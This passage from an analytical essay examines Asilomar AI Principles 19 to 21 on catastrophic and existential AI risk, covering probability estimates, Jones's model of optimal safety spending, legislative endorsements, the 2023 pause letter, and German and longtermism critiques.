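The aviation figure is of limited use here because it is a rate per flight. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so a few serious accidents still happen, and it isn't clear what would count as one "flight" for AI. The rule doesn't depend on the figure. Price infers from the rule that people who want to set the risk aside need a much better case than people who want to investigate it. This is convincing for investigation, which takes few resources, but less convincing for measures that would sacrifice more, such as a long halt to AI development.

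### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, doubt that anyone can produce the numbers such a rule needs. They set out their argument in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement.

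Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a tournament held in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with training and strong records in forecasting, was 0.38%. Multiplying the experts' range by eight billion people gives an expected loss of 20 million to 960 million lives. "Commensurate" effort would therefore vary almost fiftyfold across that range, which already leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the experts' estimates.

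Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record can't show whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster who rates one-in-a-million dangers at 1% could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because restrictions would probably make existential risk worse.

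A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high. This is a strong reply, because a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess about the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom, whereas Price puts it on those who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe. They disagree largely about which mistake would be worse, and better forecasts would not settle that.

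Some researchers still hope to find out which forecasters to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, since nobody can check forecasts of AGI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports discouraging first results from the 2022 tournament. Across 38 questions with known answers, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

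The same results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts, if we trust anyone's forecasts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Both estimates proved much too low when AI reached that level in July 2025.

### What the risk would justify spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones took a probability as given and calculated how much money it would justify. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, was not interpreting Principle 21, but his calculation gives an idea of what "commensurate" could mean in money. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

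s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the probability of extinction, v is the value in years of consumption of the rest of a person's life, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. So δ × v is an expected impact, and η is the tractability that Soares found missing from the principle. With values that Jones considered low (η = 0.01, δ = 1% and v = 180), the right-hand side is 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

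His full model lets the risk and its tractability change as spending rises. The main assumptions are:

- Without any spending, there is a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

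On these assumptions the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The answer changes a lot when he alters one assumption at a time:

| Change to the assumptions | Best annual spending (% of GDP) |
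|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

When spending becomes more effective, the best amount to spend can fall. If a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, for example, the best amount falls because a smaller sum removes most of that risk. Soares's rule that attention should be proportional to its usefulness therefore needs a qualification too. Usefulness is a guide to where the next dollar should go, but not to how large the total should be.

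Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. With the other assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1% is low enough for the best amount to be zero. So a small probability of extinction, which Yampolskiy argues matters greatly, doesn't always justify spending, at least if only people alive today count.

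The dispute over probabilities greatly affects how much spending is justified. Spread evenly over the decades to 2100, the median superforecaster's 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, which under Jones's model would justify no spending. The median AI expert's 3% is a little under 0.4% per decade, which would justify about 5% of GDP a year. The comparison is rough because Jones starts from the risk without any spending on safety, and the forecasters presumably expected some.

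Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *Future-proofing*, a syndicated newspaper column in DT Next, cites an estimate of a little over $100 million worldwide in 2024, compared with about $300 billion for 1% of American GDP. The estimate comes from grant databases, so it probably misses much of what AI companies spend themselves, but that spending is unlikely to explain a 3,000-fold gap.

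In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should spend much more but questions the value Jones places on a life. Jones treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths, but governments may not value it that way. Chevalier estimates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method gives over the same ten-year horizon.

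One of her explanations is that a country deflecting an asteroid would pay for it alone but protect everyone, so each country has a reason to wait for another to act. She expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that leaves safety to others can also profit from developing AI faster. Jones's model avoids the problem because one representative person both pays for safety and benefits from it. Principle 21 is open to it because the principle doesn't say who should do the planning and mitigation.

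## Who endorsed, used and criticised the principles

### California and Vermont

The California Legislature endorsed all 23 principles in August 2018. Assembly member Kevin Kiley had introduced the resolution, ACR 215, in April. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors, and no member of either house voted against it. Kiley told GovTech that he was using the resolution to start a dialogue between researchers and legislators and to "put some of these issues on people's radar".

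The resolution is a statement of opinion. Legislators expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, but they did not require any agency to plan for advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

A second attempt in 2023, ACR 96, had almost the same text but failed. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August, the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August, and it went no further. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, wrongly lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. That was the last day of the legislative session, so somebody may have mistaken the date it lapsed for the date it passed. ACR 96 would not have been legally binding even if the Senate had adopted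 it.

On the day ACR 96 reached the Judiciary Committee, another AI resolution, SCR 17, completed its passage. In it, legislators backed the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which deals with matters such as discrimination and privacy (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2023). Nothing in the record shows that senators chose one resolution over the other.

Legislators may not have had Principle 21 in mind when they supported the list. In *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of ACR 96, Julie Salley noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had just signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. She wrote that the resolution did not "speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement, although she had reprinted Principle 21, which names existential risks, one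 page earlier. No organisation registered support or opposition, which is unsurprising because the resolution imposed no requirements.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, relied on Principles 20 and 21 when he testified to Vermont legislators in 2021. The following year, Vermont passed a law on the state's own use of AI. The law required a Division of Artificial Intelligence to propose a code of ethics for AI in state government, and another agency to make an inventory of the state's automated decision systems. Neither duty is about catastrophic risk, so the law is not evidence that Aguirre's use of the two principles persuaded anyone.

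### Comparisons with other codes

Many organisations published ethical codes for AI in 2017 and 2018, and scholars soon began to compare them. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) examined six of these codes, including the Asilomar list, and sorted their contents under five headings. Four came from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm), autonomy and justice. The fifth was "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand AI systems and hold someone responsible for them.

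"An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society", the AI4People paper, placed Principle 19 under non-maleficence and described it as a call for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities". The principle is about being cautious in what people assume about those limits, but this description makes it sound like a warning against building very capable systems. Someone could follow the principle perfectly and still do a great deal of harm. Francesca Rossi, one of the paper's co-authors, had discussed Principle 19 with Ariel Conn, so the mistake didn't come from unfamiliarity with the list.

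Floridi and colleagues found the Asilomar list "quite specific" about dangers. Under non-maleficence, they cited Principles 18, 19 and 22 as examples but not Principle 21, which fits the heading much better than Principle 19 does. The other codes they quoted were vaguer. IEEE wanted to "avoid misuse", and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, wanted AI to operate "within secure constraints". A European Commission advisory group came closest to Principle 21 when it wrote about preserving "the basic preconditions for life on our planet", but Floridi and colleagues treated this as a point about sustainability.

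*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a larger comparison by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, has a category for considering long-term effects under professional responsibility, so other codes shared some concern with the long term. But designers can consider long-term effects without thinking about extinction, and the Asilomar list seems to have been unusual in naming existential risk. Blue and Hogan cite the same comparison when they say that the Asilomar list helped to set the agenda for later codes. Their claim is about the whole list and doesn't show that later drafters adopted Principles 19 to 21.

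### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known use of Principle 20 is in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI quoted the principle in full and wrote that "this level of planning and management is not happening", because AI companies were in an "out-of-control race". FLI asked the companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

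The letter specified much that Principle 20 leaves out, including who should act, which systems were covered and how long the pause should last. It also proposed a test, that systems should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisation was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

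But the pause doesn't follow from Principle 20 alone. Someone could accept that advanced AI deserves far more care and still think that companies should provide it while they continue training. To justify the pause, FLI added a rule that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Principle 20 allows work to go ahead with enough care, while the letter's rule requires good evidence of safety first. Six months also looks short for meeting that standard, because researchers had no agreed way to prove a large AI model safe.

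FLI has published two signature counts for the letter, 31,810 and 33,705. To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, the letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four were among the letter's critics. Blue and Hogan report that they objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", which they said exaggerate what the systems can do and attribute agency to them, drawing attention away from the responsibility of the companies that build and profit from them.

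The complaint about language is fair, and it applies more to the letter than to Principle 20, which doesn't mention minds. The complaint about responsibility is weaker, because FLI asked for companies to be liable for harm caused by AI and wrote that decisions about the technology must not be left to "unelected tech leaders".

In May 2023 a member of the California State Assembly introduced AJR 6, which copied much of the letter's text, including the reference to Principle 20, and urged the federal government to impose the six-month moratorium. The Assembly referred it to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, where it stalled (CalMatters, 2023). Two months later the same committee approved ACR 96 by 10 votes to 0. Its members were evidently more willing to endorse a principle about "commensurate care" than to advance a measure specifying what that care required.

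The companies did not pause, and a year later Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up". He welcomed new government action, including President Biden's executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act and a declaration on AI safety signed by 28 countries, though he didn't show that the letter had caused any of it. He concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". In 2017, by contrast, FLI had invited company researchers to help write the principles and hoped they would follow them voluntarily.

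### From proportionate care to prohibition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) went further in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which it dates to 22 September 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. FLI has reported 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as for the pause letter.

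Principles 20 and 21 call for effort in proportion to the stakes, so work can always continue, however dangerous it is. Under the 2025 statement, no amount of effort is enough until scientists and the public agree. The statement also treats a lack of expert consensus about safety as a reason to forbid superintelligence, whereas in Principle 19 the lack of consensus is a reason to avoid assuming that AI will stay below some level.

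Someone who accepted the principles in 2017 needn't accept the ban. Principle 23 allows superintelligence to be developed for the benefit of all humanity, and a signatory might think that delay would sacrifice too many benefits. But supporting the ban is compatible with the principles if the expected harm is large enough, since a ban could then be the only mitigation "commensurate" with it.

### The German objections

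Two German publications, which were not independent of each other, argued in 2018 that the principles were too permissive. Malte Rehbein, who teaches digital humanities at the University of Passau, wrote *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* for *FIfF-Kommunikation*, the magazine of an association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility. He also co-wrote *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) for the Federation of German Scientists, which traces its origins to a 1957 protest by physicists against nuclear weapons.

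Both rely on the precautionary principle, the rule in European law that people should act against a possible serious danger before they are certain of it. Bartosch and colleagues applied this rule to each of the three Asilomar principles.

They objected that Principle 19 rules out assumptions about technical limits and so avoids setting "red lines" for AI development. They argued that because states don't know whether or when strong AI will arrive, or how dangerous it would be, they should agree on such lines in advance and enforce them. Like Banavar, they confused assuming a limit with imposing one. Principle 19 helps the case for red lines, because people who are sure a system can never exist have no reason to forbid it.

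Their objection to Principle 20 is better. They asked who decides what level of care is appropriate. But their main complaint was that the drafters never asked whether it is permissible to accept, without compelling reasons, a profound change in the history of life whose direction nobody can foresee. The instruction to plan for advanced AI assumes that somebody will build it. Bartosch and colleagues replied that societies have sometimes given up technologies, such as chemical and biological weapons and CFC coolants.

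They acknowledged that these examples were weak. Societies usually gave up such technologies only after harm had occurred and a clear majority, especially among elites, refused to accept the danger. Sometimes other countries took advantage of one country's restraint. Waiting for harm is a serious problem with a technology whose worst failure might leave nobody to learn from it. This history gives more reason to act early than to expect governments to do so.

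On Principle 21, they pointed out that it requires "efforts" rather than success, so a company could make every required effort, fail, and still have complied. They argued that any more than negligible risk of catastrophe should immediately trigger "all necessary measures to avert danger".

Bartosch and colleagues were right about the wording, but their replacement needs a threshold for "negligible", which is as hard to agree on as the "expected impact" in the original. And if no measure short of a ban can guarantee success, their rule amounts to a ban on any AI with a non-negligible risk of catastrophe. They were willing to consider banning strong AI, though they acknowledged that someone would probably ignore the ban.

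Rehbein saw the same permissiveness in the vote at Asilomar. The 90% rule let a little over 10% of participants block a restriction. He argued that the precautionary principle should instead require 90% to approve a use of the technology before anyone may go ahead with it. The comparison is imperfect, because participants were voting on statements of principle and had no power to permit or forbid anything. But he was right that the high threshold favoured those who wanted fewer restrictions, since development continued whenever a proposed restriction failed.

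Rehbein also thought that, because legislation is slow, there ought to be a moratorium on AI development until societies had settled the urgent questions, but that economic interests and power politics made a moratorium hardly conceivable. He wrote this five years before FLI asked for a pause, which the companies ignored. The 2025 statement comes close to what he wanted because it makes broad agreement a condition for going ahead, though there is no evidence that FLI took the idea from him.

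### A longtermist agenda?

The German critics wanted stronger action against future catastrophe, but two Canadian scholars, Blue and Hogan, think the principles' emphasis on catastrophe is itself harmful. They argue that FLI used the principles to promote longtermism, kept the public out of the process and helped the technology industry to control how governments regulate it.

Their argument rests on a comparison with the 1975 meeting that made Asilomar famous, where about 140 scientists discussed recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The scientists had already observed a voluntary moratorium, and they concentrated on laboratory safety, which they understood well. Most worked in publicly funded research. Paul Berg, who organised the meeting, warned in 2008 that this approach would come "too late" once corporate scientists dominated a field.

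In Blue and Hogan's account, the AI conference differed in each respect. Participants speculated about distant dangers, many had a financial interest in AI, and FLI asked for a moratorium only years after publishing the principles. AI systems were already causing well-documented harm through surveillance, discrimination and poor working conditions. Leading scholars of those harms, including Gebru and Bender, did not participate.

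The criticism of the process is convincing. FLI chose who could take part, and agreement among 90% of its guests is no evidence of what other people would have accepted. Members of the public could sign the finished list but not change it.

The charge of longtermism is weaker as a criticism of the text. Blue and Hogan write that the principles assume AI will develop superintelligence, but Principle 19 begins with the premise that there is no consensus on how capable AI can become. Principle 21 covers all risks, including present ones, and people can support it without counting future generations. Jones, for example, calculated that heavy spending on safety was justified when counting only people alive today. FLI may well have had longtermist motives, but many signatories had other reasons, which could be good regardless of FLI's motives.

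Blue and Hogan claim that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention from present harms. This claim resembles Weld's worry about distraction, and it can be tested. The mathematician Olle Häggström distinguishes AI safety, which concentrates on existential risk, from AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, argues that the two fields need not compete. If total attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, more for one field means less for the other. But concern about extinction might increase the total by making people take all of AI's effects more seriously, and some of the extra attention would then go to present harms.

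He cites two preliminary studies. Grunewald (2023) found that AI ethics had gained substantially on several measures of attention and resources by the end of 2023, after the open letters that spring. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with problems in AI ethics.

The experiment is the better evidence, because the rise in 2023 could have come from the popularity of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, acknowledges that neither study is conclusive. Still, the two studies make it hard to say confidently that one concern crowds out the other. Neither study addresses Blue and Hogan's complaint about who gets to set the agenda, which would still apply if both fields had plenty of money.

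Häggström also proposes that we stop calling existential risk from AI a "long-term" issue, since many experts now expect the decisive advances within ten years. FLI's heading for Principles 19 to 23, "Longer-term Issues", is outdated for the same reason.

### Practice in 2026

Some companies now test for dangers that Principle 21 covers. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, "High" and "Critical", and rates its models against them.

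With a rating of this kind, testers don't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which is one difficulty with Principle 21. They measure what a system can do and compare it with a threshold fixed in advance. However, capability is only part of expected impact, as Weld's examples showed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the millions of deaths people usually mean by catastrophic risk from AI.

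Unlike the 2018 resolution, the act identifies who has to plan and allows the state to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company largely decides how much mitigation its plan should contain. The German objection to the word "efforts" applies here too, because a developer could publish a weak plan, follow it and comply with the law even if the plan failed to prevent a disaster.
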